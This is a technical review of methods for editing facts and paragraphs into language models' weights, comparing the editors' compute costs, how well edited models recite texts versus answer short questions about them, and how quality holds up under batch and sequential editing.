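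Two results from other papers come close to showing whether more reliable edits need more compute. Su and colleagues gave AnyEdit and μKE the same chunk size and 25 steps per vector, but μKE used more compute because each of its steps generally processes more text. Wang and colleagues tracked an UnKE-style search and found that the target tokens reached an average probability of 0.9 after about 15 steps. The last ten steps may still be necessary, because with that average, up to 24 tokens in a 120-token text could have a probability of one half or less.

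ROME's stopping rule has the same problem with long texts. It ends the search when the error falls below 0.05, which for a one-token answer means a probability of about 0.95. If the error is an average over 120 tokens, the total can still be as high as 6. A token with a probability of one half contributes about 0.69, so as many as eight tokens could still be at that level, where another word might be equally likely or more so. To guarantee that every target token has a probability above one half, the average has to fall below

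$$\frac{\log 2}{120} \approx 0.0058$$

which is almost nine times stricter than ROME's threshold. A paragraph may therefore need more steps than a short fact even when the editor uses only one target vector.

A better rule would be to check after each step whether every target token is already the most probable one. The forward pass already produces these probabilities, so the check would add almost no compute. It tests the edited model directly in fine-tuning but only the inserted vectors in UnKE or AnyEdit, so with those two methods the editor would need to run the text through the model again after changing the weights. This extra pass takes about 2.2 trillion operations, or 2 per cent of a full 25-step search, and would catch edits that failed in the final stage.

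Stopping at the first perfect recitation could still be too early. Further steps make the target tokens more probable, which might help the model recite the text when a question is reworded, but they might also change more unrelated answers. A useful test would measure the target tokens' probability, recitation under reworded questions, and changes to unrelated answers at each step.

Such a test would also have to tune the learning rate for each editor, because the rate determines how far each step moves the weights. When Deng and colleagues trained LoRA at EasyEdit's default rate of 0.005, the loss fell, jumped and then fell again. It converged normally at 0.0005, and they settled on 0.0002. A method that seems to need 50 steps at one rate might need only 20 at another, so the published step counts do not show the minimum each method needs.

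## Does a model that can recite the text also know what it says?

A model that can recite a text usually answers questions about it poorly. After an UnKE edit, Llama2-7B-Chat scores 99.6 for similarity when Deng and colleagues ask for the whole paragraph, but its FactScore on short questions about that paragraph is only 42.5. When they leave the weights unchanged and put the paragraph in the prompt, the FactScore is 94.6, so the questions are easy for this model when it has the text in front of it.

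Deng and colleagues reply that a prompted model only has to find the answer in the prompt, while an edited model has to retrieve it from its weights. That's fair, but it doesn't explain the failure. The edited model can write out nearly every word of the paragraph, so its weights must hold the answer in some form.

One likely reason is that UnKE ties the text to one question. "What does George Rankin do for a living?" probably produces a hidden state similar to that question's, so the model recites the same text. But "How long has George Rankin been in politics?" may not, and the edit didn't train the model to answer it.

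### Short questions on newer models

Wang and colleagues, who developed FABLE, also built UnFine, a test made up of short questions about the texts in UnKEBench and the two invented parts of AKEW. GPT-4o picks out the key phrases in each correct answer, and the hit rate is the percentage of those phrases that appear in the model's answer. If the correct answer is "City council member and state representative", a model that mentions only the second job scores 50%.

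These are the results for the UnKEBench texts:

| Editor | Llama3-8B, whole text (ROUGE-L) / short questions (hit rate) | Qwen2.5-7B, whole text / short questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 / 5.0 | 23.7 / 3.9 |
| MEMIT | 49.6 / 12.5 | 49.9 / 11.1 |
| UnKE | 93.4 / 20.6 | 90.2 / 12.9 |
| AnyEdit | 90.3 / 23.7 | 92.0 / 17.6 |
| FABLE | 97.8 / 53.3 | 97.4 / 31.4 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, UnKE beats MEMIT by 40 points at recitation and by less than 2 at answering short questions.

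One text says that the New York Philharmonic and the London Symphony Orchestra have performed the work of a composer, Kathy Saltzman. After an UnKE edit, Llama3-8B recited the text correctly, but when asked which groups had performed Saltzman's work, its answer was that Saltzman was a talented musician. Qwen2.5-7B named two other orchestras after the same edit. After a MEMIT edit, Qwen2.5-7B named the right orchestras but could not recite the text. Both orchestras are famous, so the correct answer may have been luck.

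### Facts that depend on the text before them

In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict each token of AKEW paragraphs from the ones before it, without any question, and then asked about the facts in order. ROUGE scores were up to 56 per cent lower for facts near the end than for those at the start.

Next, they put the text that preceded each fact back into the prompt, after making sure it didn't contain the answer. The probability of the correct answer recovered almost completely. The models had learned the late facts, but mainly as continuations of the earlier sentences. Zhou and colleagues call this context reliance.

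Simple remedies didn't stop scores from declining for facts later in the passage. Training on each sentence separately helped slightly with late facts but hurt early ones, perhaps because a sentence beginning with "he" doesn't identify the person on its own. Training on paraphrases lowered scores at every position. The decline from early to late facts persisted with more training steps, and across models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, it was steeper in the larger ones.

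Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, based on a one-layer model trained for a single gradient step. To predict the next token, the model attends to only two earlier tokens, one relevant and one incidental. The gradient step makes the new answer more likely for that pair of tokens.

For example, suppose the model pays equal attention to both tokens, the relevant token alone gives the old answer a score of 0.71, and the step size is 0.8. With both tokens present, the new answer scores 0.8 and the old one 0.5. Without the extra token, the new answer drops to 0.57 and the old one rises to 0.71, so the model goes back to its old answer.

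Zhou and colleagues conclude that context reliance is an inherent consequence of gradient-based training, but the theorem, which assumes a step size below 1, only shows that it can happen. With a step of 1.2, the new answer in this example would score 0.85 without the extra token and rank first. The experiment with the restored text is much stronger evidence.

### COIN: predicting from the last few words

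COIN, the remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose, fine-tunes one MLP matrix with three terms in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \frac{\alpha}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t)\big) + \beta\,\big\|(W-W_0)K_0K_0^{\top}\big\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary training error on a text of $T$ tokens. The second term compares the model's prediction from all the text so far with its prediction from only the last $k$ tokens, where $k$ is five for chat models. The second term is large if the model can name Rankin's causes only after reading the whole paragraph.

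The third term limits changes to the matrix's outputs for ordinary text. $K_0$ holds up to 100,000 keys from Wikipedia, and $W_0$ is the original matrix. Zhou and colleagues say this term is equivalent to penalising the change in outputs directly, but the term gives extra weight to the directions that the keys use most.

Before editing, Llama3-8B had a ROUGE-L score of 17.5 on UnKEBench's short questions. The score was lower with UnKE (17.1) and AnyEdit (13.6), and higher with plain fine-tuning on the text (36.0) and COIN (44.5). On AKEW, COIN reduced the drop in ROUGE between the first and last facts from 41.8 to 22.9 per cent.

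Context reliance explains only part of this improvement. On UnKEBench, adding only the second term to fine-tuning raised the score by 3.2 points, while adding only the third raised it by 4.7. The third term seems to help by keeping answers short. When Zhou and colleagues asked for the birth date of a biologist, Kalevi Kull, a fine-tuned model began reciting a sentence about a birth certificate, while COIN's model gave only the date. On AKEW's sentence-completion questions, where the prompt looks more like the original text, the second term added 6.9 points and the third added almost nothing.

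These scores for UnKE are lower than those from Wang and colleagues, who found that it did help somewhat with short questions. The prompts may explain the difference, because Zhou and colleagues set aside five UnKEBench items as worked examples for the model. Both groups still found that UnKE's recitation scores greatly overstate how well the model can use the text.

COIN needs extra forward passes for the short windows, but Zhou and colleagues didn't time them. If COIN makes the comparison at every position of a 120-token text, the windows add about 600 tokens to each step. 25 steps would then take about 580 trillion operations, roughly twice the estimate for UnKE and five times that for FT-UKE.

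### Training on focused views

Wu, Zhang and colleagues offered another explanation in *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (October 2026). During training, the model sees the correct text up to each token, so later tokens are easier to predict even before the edit. The loss for a late fact therefore starts low, and training has less error to correct. The loss still fell towards the end of the text when they shuffled the sentences, so the fall wasn't just due to easier sentences coming last.

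Their method, FOVEATED, makes the earlier text less dependable during training. Llama and Qwen models keep track of word order by rotating the vectors that attention compares, with an angle that depends on each token's position. FOVEATED adds a random whole number $d$ to the positions of an earlier sentence. The attention score between the current token $t$ and a token $s$ in that sentence becomes

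$$\tilde{a}_{ts} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\,\mathrm{Re}\big(q_t^{*}\,e^{i(s+d-t)\Theta}\,k_s\big)$$

Here $q_t$ and $k_s$ are the query and key vectors before rotation, $n$ is their length and $\Theta$ sets the rotation speeds. With $d=0$, this is the normal attention score. Each earlier sentence and the question get their own shift $d$, which changes at every training step. The sentence that the model is learning keeps its normal positions, and FOVEATED removes all the shifts after the edit.

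The shifts are small when the base editor is fine-tuning. FOVEATED rounds a random number with a standard deviation of 1, so $d$ is zero about 38 per cent of the time and one token in either direction about 48 per cent of the time. For μKE and UnKE, the standard deviation is 16.

The paper's main theorem splits the average loss over these shifted views into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(m_d)] = \ell(m_0 - \Delta) + R, \qquad \ell(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$$

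The margin $m$ measures how strongly the model favours the correct token, and $m_0$ is its normal value. $\Delta$ is the average fall in the margin, and $R$ grows when the model's confidence varies between views. Suppose the normal margin is 2, for a loss of 0.13, and the shifted views give margins of 3 and −1 equally often. Their average is 1, so $\Delta = 1$. The first part of the loss is then 0.31 and $R$ is 0.37, for a total of 0.68, so training has about five times as much error to reduce. The theorem doesn't guarantee that $\Delta$ is positive, so the paper has to assume that the earlier text was helping the prediction.

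The researchers added FOVEATED to five editors. These are the hit rates on UnFine's CounterFact texts:

| Editor | Llama3.1-8B, without / with FOVEATED | Qwen2.5-7B, without / with FOVEATED |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 71.2 / 77.2 | 61.4 / 76.5 |
| COIN (simplified) | 63.3 / 67.3 | 57.7 / 60.9 |
| FT-M | 62.1 / 67.1 | 36.5 / 42.5 |
| μKE | 42.3 / 40.5 | 30.1 / 38.5 |
| UnKE | 37.0 / 40.7 | 29.5 / 38.2 |

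FOVEATED helps in nine of the ten cases, but the choice of editor usually matters more. The UnKEBench texts are harder. FT-M makes Llama3.1-8B recite them perfectly, with a ROUGE-L of 100.0, but the hit rate on short questions is only 34.8. This version of FT-M is very similar to FT-UKE, since both train the same kind of matrix in one layer on the whole answer. FT-UKE therefore probably has the same weakness, despite its excellent recitation scores.

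FOVEATED clearly works, but it leaves most of the decline on later facts in place. The average gain from the fifth question onwards was about 6 points, similar to the gain on the second to fourth questions. This suggests that low starting losses are not the main problem, because FOVEATED would then have helped most with late facts. With LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the share of each correct answer's words that the model produced in order from 59 to 85 per cent for the first UnKEBench question, but only from 24 to 36 per cent for the seventh.

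FOVEATED also makes editing slower. FT-M's edit time rose from 3.1 to 13.7 seconds, probably because the model has to process the text separately for each sentence. μKE's rose from 5.7 to 21.3 seconds, mostly because FOVEATED first finds a target for each sentence and then writes these targets into layers 4 to 6. On Llama3.1-8B, FT-M's average on six general tests also fell from 60.8 to 57.4 with FOVEATED. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average barely changed.

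### FABLE: training on the questions themselves

FABLE takes the most direct approach by training the model on short questions about the text before teaching it to recite the paragraph. During the recitation stage, it also keeps layer 7's outputs for the short questions unchanged. This gives FABLE the highest hit rate in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but each edit takes about ten times as long as with UnKE.

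Most of the gain in hit rate seems to come from the questions, not from FABLE's two stages. Wang and colleagues gave UnKE the same question-answer pairs and got these results on Llama3-8B:

| Method | Whole text (ROUGE-L) | Short questions (hit rate) |
|---|---|---|
| UnKE | 93.4 | 20.6 |
| UnKE with the question-answer pairs | 92.1 | 54.1 |
| FABLE, one wording per question | 98.8 | 46.9 |
| FABLE, five wordings per question | 97.8 | 53.3 |
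| FABLE without the recitation stage | 9.1 | 55.0 |

The paper describes UnKE's improvement on short questions as slight and its loss in recitation as significant, but the hit rate on short questions rose by about 34 points, while ROUGE-L, which measures recitation, fell by about 1. FABLE's real advantage over UnKE with the extra data is better recitation. The last row shows that a model can answer many questions about a text that it can't recite at all.

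The position of the edit also matters. When Wang and colleagues inserted the facts at the subject's last token, as ROME does, the hit rate fell to 42.4. Several questions about Saltzman share that token, so their targets probably interfere with each other.

FABLE's training questions probably overlap heavily with UnKEBench's test questions, because language models wrote both sets from the same short texts (GPT-4o for training and ChatGPT for testing). A model's owner could generate training questions the same way in practice, so the approach is legitimate, but the scores are weak evidence of how well the edited model would answer questions that GPT-4o didn't anticipate.

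Training on generated questions may not be necessary. On the UnKEBench texts, LoRA with FOVEATED reached a hit rate of 61.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, where FABLE reached 31.4. The two were close on the Llama models, at 56.8 on Llama3.1-8B and 53.3 on Llama3-8B. These numbers come from different papers with different prompts, so the comparison is approximate. Wu and colleagues left FABLE out of their tests because it uses extra training data.

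### When the model has to answer freely

Standard tests of edits to short facts have a similar problem. They often check whether the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, or they supply the correct earlier tokens while the model predicts the next one. Neither method requires the model to produce the answer by itself.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on changed facts and asked it questions that combined two to four facts. The model preferred the new answer to the old one 71.7 per cent of the time, but its output matched the new answer exactly only 5.6 per cent of the time. The gap between the two measures is very large, even allowing for how strict exact matching is.

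Li and colleagues used a more realistic test, following *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025). They asked the model to reason step by step, let it write until it stopped, and had GPT-4.1 judge the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama3-8B after 1,000 edits in series:

| Editor | ZsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 0.6 | 12.7 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
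| FT-M | 16.6 | 27.9 | 34.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7 | 61.0 | 18.2 |
| EtCon | 73.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 |

In Fang and colleagues' test, which compared probabilities, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9 per cent of CounterFact edits to the same model.

These scores are low partly because the models were tested with free generation and partly because a long series of edits can ruin a model. After editing with MEMIT, the model also answered almost no unrelated questions correctly. FT-M did much less damage on ZsRE, where accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 38.6 to 29.3 per cent, so its score of 16.6 is better evidence of a gap between learning a fact and using it.

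### EtCon's second stage

EtCon addresses this gap by adding reinforcement learning after its fast edit. For each edited question, the model writes eight complete answers, and a simple program scores them. It gives 0.7 for a correct final answer, 0.15 for no extra material, 0.1 for consistent reasoning and 0.05 for the right format. Training then makes the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely and the others less likely.

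Suppose two of the eight answers score the full 1 and the other six, wrong but otherwise fine, score 0.3. The average is 0.475, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.525 and each wrong one −0.175. If all eight are wrong in the same way, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This may be why reinforcement learning alone raised the unedited Llama3-8B's ZsRE score only from 2.8 to 5.2 per cent. When applied after an FT-M edit, reinforcement learning raised the score from 16.6 to 62.9 per cent.

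Nearly all of EtCon's measured success comes from its second stage. On CounterFact, the fast edit alone got 3.3 per cent right, and the complete method got 67.1 per cent. Accuracy on reworded questions rose from 1.8 to 53.4 per cent, but accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 30.2 to 24.2 per cent.

The smaller rewards matter because the model can otherwise earn the main reward while still giving the old answer. Without the reward for clean answers, it sometimes gave both the new and the old answer, such as "United States of America, Portugal" for a football coach's citizenship. Without the reward for consistency, it sometimes gave the new answer and immediately corrected it to the old one. Removing either reward cut the success rate by 11 to 16 points.

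Models edited with EtCon still reason poorly with the new facts. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly in a test that required using an edited fact to work out something else.

Li and colleagues report that 15 steps of the second stage took about an hour, but they don't say how many edits the run covered. Their test sets have 1,000 facts each. If one run covered all 1,000, the hour adds 3.6 seconds per edit, or about 29 GPU-seconds if it used the eight H800 GPUs they list. They also list 100 steps for this stage, which at the same speed would take 6.7 hours, or 24 seconds per edit. Someone changing a single fact couldn't divide the time among many edits.

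### What a reliable edit costs if recitation isn't enough

Recitation is the right measure when the exact wording matters, as in a poem, a contract clause or a piece of code, but it's a poor measure for a company announcement. Users are more likely to ask about a fact in the announcement, such as who the new chief executive is, than to ask for the whole text. An edit that adds this kind of text should therefore count as reliable only if the model can answer questions about the individual facts in free generation.

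By this stricter standard, the specialised editors still don't justify the compute they use. In the FOVEATED tests, FT-M took 3.1 seconds, compared with 5.7 for μKE, and did better than both μKE and UnKE on short questions, though its lead was small on the UnKEBench texts with Qwen2.5-7B. But the edit that uses the least compute is no longer good enough, because it often leaves the model unable to answer most of the questions.

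Extra computation seems to help here if it is used to teach the model to use each fact without the surrounding text. LoRA may be a better starting point than training one matrix, because on the CounterFact texts LoRA without FOVEATED beat FT-M with it. This isn't settled, though, because LoRA did worse than fine-tuning one matrix when Zhou and colleagues applied it only to the MLPs and trained on text without a question.

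None of these papers tests fine-tuning one layer on both the paragraph and FABLE's question-answer pairs. For a text with ten facts, five wordings of each question at 30 tokens per pair would add 1,500 tokens to every step. Even if the time grew in proportion to the number of tokens, FT-M's time would rise from 3.1 seconds to about 36, roughly a tenth of FABLE's. With one wording per question, which gave FABLE most of its gain, FT-M would take about 10 seconds.

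## What happens to cost and quality when there are many edits?

A model's owner can add 1,000 texts to the model in one update (batch editing) or one after another (sequential editing). Batch editing spreads the fixed work of each update over more texts and usually damages the model much less. After 500 sequential paragraph edits, most editing methods leave the model worse at reciting the texts than it was before any edits.

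### Spreading the fixed costs

An editor does some work once per model, some once per update and some once per text. For $n$ texts in batches of $b$, the average time per text is roughly

$$\frac{T}{n} = \frac{P}{n} + \frac{U}{b} + S$$

where $P$ is precomputation, $U$ is the work for each update, such as inverting large matrices, and $S$ is the work for each text, mainly the search for its target vectors. In sequential editing $b$ is 1, so more edits spread $P$ but not $U$.

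Suppose that preparation takes one hour and each edit then takes 16.4 seconds, the time that Jiang and colleagues measured for MEMIT:

| Number of edits | Preparation per edit | Total per edit | Total for all edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 360 s | 376 s | 63 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3.6 s | 20 s | 5.6 hours |
| 100,000 | 0.04 s | 16.4 s | 19 days |

Preparation accounts for almost all of the cost of ten edits but very little of the cost of 100,000, most of which comes from the 16.4 seconds that each edit takes.

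Batching reduces the part of that time spent calculating weights, but the editor still has to search for a target vector for every fact. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) timed AlphaEdit's weight calculation for 500 short facts on Llama3-8B. The calculation took 1,314 seconds (2.6 per fact) with one fact per update and 22 seconds (0.04 per fact) in batches of 100.

UnKE could save even more computation, because most of its operations, about 157 trillion per update by the earlier count, go to processing 20 protective texts at every training step. If a batch of 64 new texts shares one set of protective texts, UnKE's total falls from 271 trillion operations per new text to about 116 trillion, almost as low as FT-UKE's.

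### Batches of paragraphs

Deng and colleagues tested UnKE on Llama2-7B-Chat with batches of up to 64 UnKEBench texts:

| Batch size | Similarity, original / reworded question | ROUGE-L, original / reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6 / 93.1 | 98.7 / 77.7 |
| 8 | 99.6 / 88.3 | 99.1 / 66.6 |
| 64 | 99.8 / 85.2 | 99.5 / 60.5 |

The paper calls the loss on reworded questions slight. That is fair for similarity but not for ROUGE-L, which drops by 17 points. The model still recites the texts when asked the exact question. FactScore on the short sub-questions also barely changes, from 42.5 for single edits to 42.9 for batches of 64.

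Xiong and colleagues went up to 100 texts, using Llama3-8B and the harder rewordings in the CounterFact part of AKEW. These are the ROUGE-L scores for original and reworded questions:

| Editor | Batch of 1 | Batch of 10 | Batch of 50 | Batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 31.4 / 15.9 | 14.2 / 12.2 | 18.5 / 13.3 | 18.7 / 13.2 |
| UnKE | 98.0 / 34.1 | 98.3 / 32.7 | 97.9 / 28.5 | 75.4 / 25.6 |
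| AnyEdit* | 100.0 / 43.3 | 99.8 / 39.0 | 48.8 / 31.8 | 45.3 / 31.4 |
| AdaLoRA-UKE | 100.0 / 75.2 | 67.6 / 26.5 | 47.4 / 29.1 | 23.5 / 18.0 |
| FT-UKE | 100.0 / 65.5 | 99.8 / 63.0 | 99.7 / 50.3 | 99.7 / 49.2 |

FT-UKE is the only method here that still produces nearly perfect recitation with 100 texts. AdaLoRA-UKE has the best score on reworded questions for single edits, but with ten texts it already scores below UnKE, AnyEdit* and FT-UKE.

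With 50 edited texts, AnyEdit* falls behind UnKE overall because its recitation collapses, though it stays ahead on reworded questions. Recitation may collapse because layer 7 has to learn more target vectors. If each text has three chunks, AnyEdit* needs 150 target vectors for 50 texts, while UnKE needs 50. UnKE's recitation starts to fail somewhere between 50 and 100 targets, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

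Xiong and colleagues average the similarity and ROUGE-L scores over original, reworded and unrelated questions, and report that FT-UKE's lead over earlier methods grows from 6.8 to 10.8 points. The lead over the best earlier method at each size is 6.8, 7.1, 6.5 and 10.8 points, and the last increase comes from UnKE's failure. FT-UKE's own average falls from 78.2 to 71.6.

MEMIT's results show why locality scores need to be read alongside the other measures. Its ROUGE-L on unrelated questions rises from 55.7 for single edits to 88.1 for batches of 100, but at that batch size its edits have almost stopped working. It scores 18.7 on the original questions, compared with 15.7 for an unedited model.

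### Why edits in sequence interfere

The editor can calculate one weight change to fit all the texts if it edits them in a batch. When it edits them in sequence, it calculates each change to fit the newest text, but that change also acts on the keys of the earlier texts.

For example, suppose that every key has length 1 and that an editor writes in a new text with the simple update $\Delta = r_2k_2^{\top}$, where $r_2$ is the gap between the new text's current and target vectors. The output for an earlier text's key $k_1$ then shifts by

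$$\Delta k_1 = r_2\,(k_2^{\top}k_1)$$

If the two keys have a cosine similarity of 0.2, the earlier text's vector moves by a fifth of the new text's gap. One such shift may be harmless, but 500 later edits that each cause a shift of this size in unrelated directions would move the vector by about $0.2 \times \sqrt{500} \approx 4.5$ times a typical gap.

*ManiEdit* measures this kind of interference for 500 UnKEBench texts edited into Qwen2.5-7B. With a penalty to protect ordinary text but no protection for earlier edits, the combined effect of later updates on an edit's keys was typically 8.7 times as strong as the effect of the edit's own update.

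Editing several layers adds another source of interference, because changing layer 4 alters the keys that reach layers 5 to 8. UnKE and FT-UKE change only one layer, but neither includes earlier edits in its training loss. UnKE's protective texts are random samples from Alpaca, so they do little to protect a paragraph about George Rankin.

### EvoEdit: protecting each edit from the next

AlphaEdit keeps weight changes out of the directions that its Wikipedia keys use, but it protects earlier edits only with a penalty. The penalty grows as edits accumulate and makes new facts harder to write in. EvoEdit instead removes each edit's directions from the ones available to later edits:

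$$P_t = P_{t-1} - QQ^{\top}$$

Here $P_t$ is the projection after edit $t$, and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the part of the new keys that $P_{t-1}$ keeps.

Suppose keys have three numbers and ordinary text uses only the first direction. The first edit has the key $(1, 1, 0)$, so EvoEdit uses the second direction for it and then excludes that direction from later edits. The next edit can use only the third direction. The first key has a zero there, so the new edit can't change the output for that key.

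The method works poorly when two keys are very similar. If the second key were $(1, 1, 0.1)$, the edit could use only the 0.1, and because EvoEdit's formula penalizes large changes, it would make only about 1 per cent of the required change.

EvoEdit works very well on short facts. Lyu and colleagues used it to write 10,000 CounterFact edits into Llama3-8B in batches of 100, and 98.3 per cent succeeded, compared with 66.8 per cent for AlphaEdit. In their test of 2,000 single edits made in sequence, accuracy on the first 100 facts fell by 2 per cent with EvoEdit and by 53 per cent with AlphaEdit.

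EvoEdit is also faster. The paper reports speed-ups of 1.98 to 3.53 times, but its table also includes one of 1.58. The measured times cover calculating the weight change and updating the projection. They appear to leave out the search for target vectors, since 500 complete searches would be unlikely to finish in the 22 seconds reported for AlphaEdit.

EvoEdit is faster than AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B, but it saves much less time per fact when edits are batched. With one fact per update, it is 2.18 times as fast and saves 3.5 seconds per fact. In batches of 100, it has its largest speed-up, 3.53 times, but its smallest saving, 0.06 seconds per fact. Its speed therefore matters mainly to someone who can't wait to collect a batch.

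### ManiEdit: 500 paragraphs in sequence

Lyu and colleagues tested EvoEdit only on short facts, but ManiEdit's experiments include it in a comparison on paragraphs. The researchers wrote 500 UnKEBench texts into each model one at a time and then tested the final model. The table gives ROUGE-L for original and reworded questions:

| Editor | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, with chunks | 1.2 / 1.1 | 16.9 / 16.7 |
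| UnKE | 1.1 / 1.2 | 8.1 / 10.6 |
| AnyEdit, with AlphaEdit's formula | 14.4 / 14.0 | 15.9 / 15.5 |
| AnyEdit++ | – | 13.2 / 13.2 |
| EvoEdit, with chunks | 9.8 / 9.9 | 16.1 / 15.2 |
| FT-UKE | – | 21.3 / 20.4 |
| MOSE | 31.8 / 31.0 | 31.7 / 30.9 |
| ManiEdit | 37.3 / 35.6 | 39.4 / 38.1 |

In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the unedited Llama3-8B scored about 24 on the original questions, and the unedited Qwen2.5-7B scored about 26. Only ManiEdit and MOSE scored higher than the unedited models. MOSE multiplies the weights by a rotation-like matrix instead of adding a change to them.

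Success on thousands of short facts doesn't carry over to paragraphs. EvoEdit's drop is the most striking, although the two tests also differ in batch size. Small errors in a vector probably matter much more when the model has to reproduce a whole paragraph.

The FT-UKE result is less reliable than the others because the comparison doesn't use the published recipe. It trains Qwen2.5-7B's last layer for 10 steps, while Xiong and colleagues train a middle layer for 25. I expect sequential fine-tuning to lose many earlier texts even with the published recipe, but this test can't show how many.

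ManiEdit protects old knowledge in two ways. For ordinary text, it uses a penalty like MEMIT's, which discourages changes in heavily used directions without forbidding them. For earlier edits, it uses a projection like EvoEdit's. The weight change is

$$\Delta_t = R_tK_t^{\top}P_{t-1}\,(P_{t-1}K_tK_t^{\top}P_{t-1} + \lambda\Sigma)^{-1}$$

where $R_t$ is the gap to the new targets, $K_t$ holds the new keys and $\Sigma$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary text. $P_0$ is the identity matrix, so every direction is available at first.

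Replacing either protection lowered the score. On Llama3-8B, ROUGE-L on the original questions fell from 37.3 to 6.4 when a penalty replaced the projection, and to 9.1 when AlphaEdit's projection replaced the penalty for ordinary text. The losses were smaller on Qwen2.5-7B, where the same changes lowered the score from 39.4 to 29.1 and 24.1, respectively.

ManiEdit protects earlier edits only approximately. It uses $P_{t-1}$ to calculate the change but doesn't multiply the finished change by $P_{t-1}$. Doing so would in theory remove all interference with earlier keys. ManiEdit instead reduces the typical interference from 8.7 times an edit's own strength to 0.3 times.

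The number of directions is also limited. The 500 texts produced 1,427 keys, and a key in Qwen2.5-7B has 18,944 numbers. If every new key uses up one direction, none will be left after about 6,600 texts. The longest test used far fewer, 1,000 texts on Llama3-8B. In that test, ManiEdit's ROUGE-L fell from 37.3 to 35.0 and MOSE's fell from 31.8 to 20.6.

ManiEdit's clearest advantage is that the model still works after many edits. After 500 edits, Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU accuracy had fallen from 70.4 to 64.9 per cent. Its score also fell by about 5 points on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and changed by about a point or less on four other language tests. With AnyEdit, MMLU accuracy fell to 9.5 per cent after only 100 edits. That is far worse than guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

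Still, a ROUGE-L of 37 means the model recites very little of the target text accurately. ManiEdit prevents a collapse, but it doesn't make long sequences of paragraph edits reliable.

An owner who keeps the original weights and all the texts can also start again from the original model each time and write everything in as one batch. This looks far safer than editing in sequence, because a model edited with FT-UKE recites texts almost perfectly in batches of 100. With ten new texts a week for ten weeks, the owner would process 10 texts the first week, 20 the next and so on, for a total of 550 instead of 100. At a few seconds per text, that is practical. Xiong and colleagues tested no more than 100 texts, so larger batches would need testing first.

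### Separating the edits that conflict

Reserving new directions for every edit may be wasteful if most edits don't affect each other. *Conflict-Aware Knowledge Editing in the Wild* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes CAKE, a method that uses graph colouring to separate only the edits that conflict. Each edit is a point, a line joins any two that conflict, and joined points must have different colours. CAKE gives conflicting edits perpendicular sets of directions in the weights.

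Suppose two edits about George Rankin conflict with each other, and a third, about cone cells, conflicts with neither. Two colours are enough, because the third edit can share a colour with either of the others. The number of separate sets therefore depends on which edits conflict with each other, not directly on the number of edits.

CAKE also represents the text as a graph of facts and relations before editing. Zhang and colleagues report that, on AKEW with Llama 3, it improves accuracy by 15.43 per cent over existing methods. This figure isn't comparable with ManiEdit's scores, which measure how closely a model reproduces whole passages.

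### Training a network to make the edits

Trained editors do most of their computation before the first edit. The best-known early example, MEND (2022), trains a small second network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a better weight change.

A gradient for one of Llama3-8B's down-projection matrices has about 59 million entries, too many for a small network to handle directly. But the gradient from a single token is a column times a row, $\delta u^{\top}$, and the two vectors together have only 18,432 entries. MEND's network turns $\delta$ and $u$ into two new vectors, $\tilde{\delta}$ and $\tilde{u}$, and the weight change is $\tilde{\delta}\tilde{u}^{\top}$. An edit therefore needs one gradient calculation and a quick run of the small network, with no search for a target vector.

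MEND's network learns from the original model, so its predictions get worse as edits change that model. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, report that trained editors tend to fail after about 100 edits. Their own method, RLEdit, trains the network on whole sequences, so that it also learns to edit models that earlier edits have already changed. Training maximises

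$$J = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\gamma^t\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{base},t} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{back},t} + \eta\|\Delta_t\|^2\right)$$

The first term covers the new fact and unrelated knowledge. The second covers recent edits, with less weight on older ones, and the third penalizes large changes. The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight of later steps in the sequence. Li and colleagues call this reinforcement learning because each edit affects the model that the next edit is applied to.

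They wrote 8,000 ZsRE facts into Llama3-8B in 400 batches of 20. These are the results, with preparation and training included in the times:

| Editor | Correct on original / reworded question (%) | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 17.1 / 16.7 | 0.34 |
| MEND | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.97 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.8 / 81.5 | 6.18 |
| RLEdit | 89.4 / 87.3 | 0.22 |

With 8,000 edits, RLEdit takes 3.6 per cent of AlphaEdit's time. The paper also reports a test with 2,000 edits, in which RLEdit takes 1.14 per cent of the time that locate-then-edit methods take. The number of edits probably explains much of the difference, because the Wikipedia statistics add four times as much time per edit with 2,000 edits as with 8,000.

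RLEdit also has a fixed training time. In the 2,000-edit test, training took nearly five minutes in total, or 0.145 seconds per edit. If just ten edits needed the same training, it would add 29 seconds to each.

UltraEdit (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is also designed to avoid this cost. Its subtitle describes it as "training-, subject-, and memory-free", meaning it needs no trained editing network, marked subject or separate store of edits. ManiEdit's comparison on paragraphs includes neither UltraEdit nor RLEdit.

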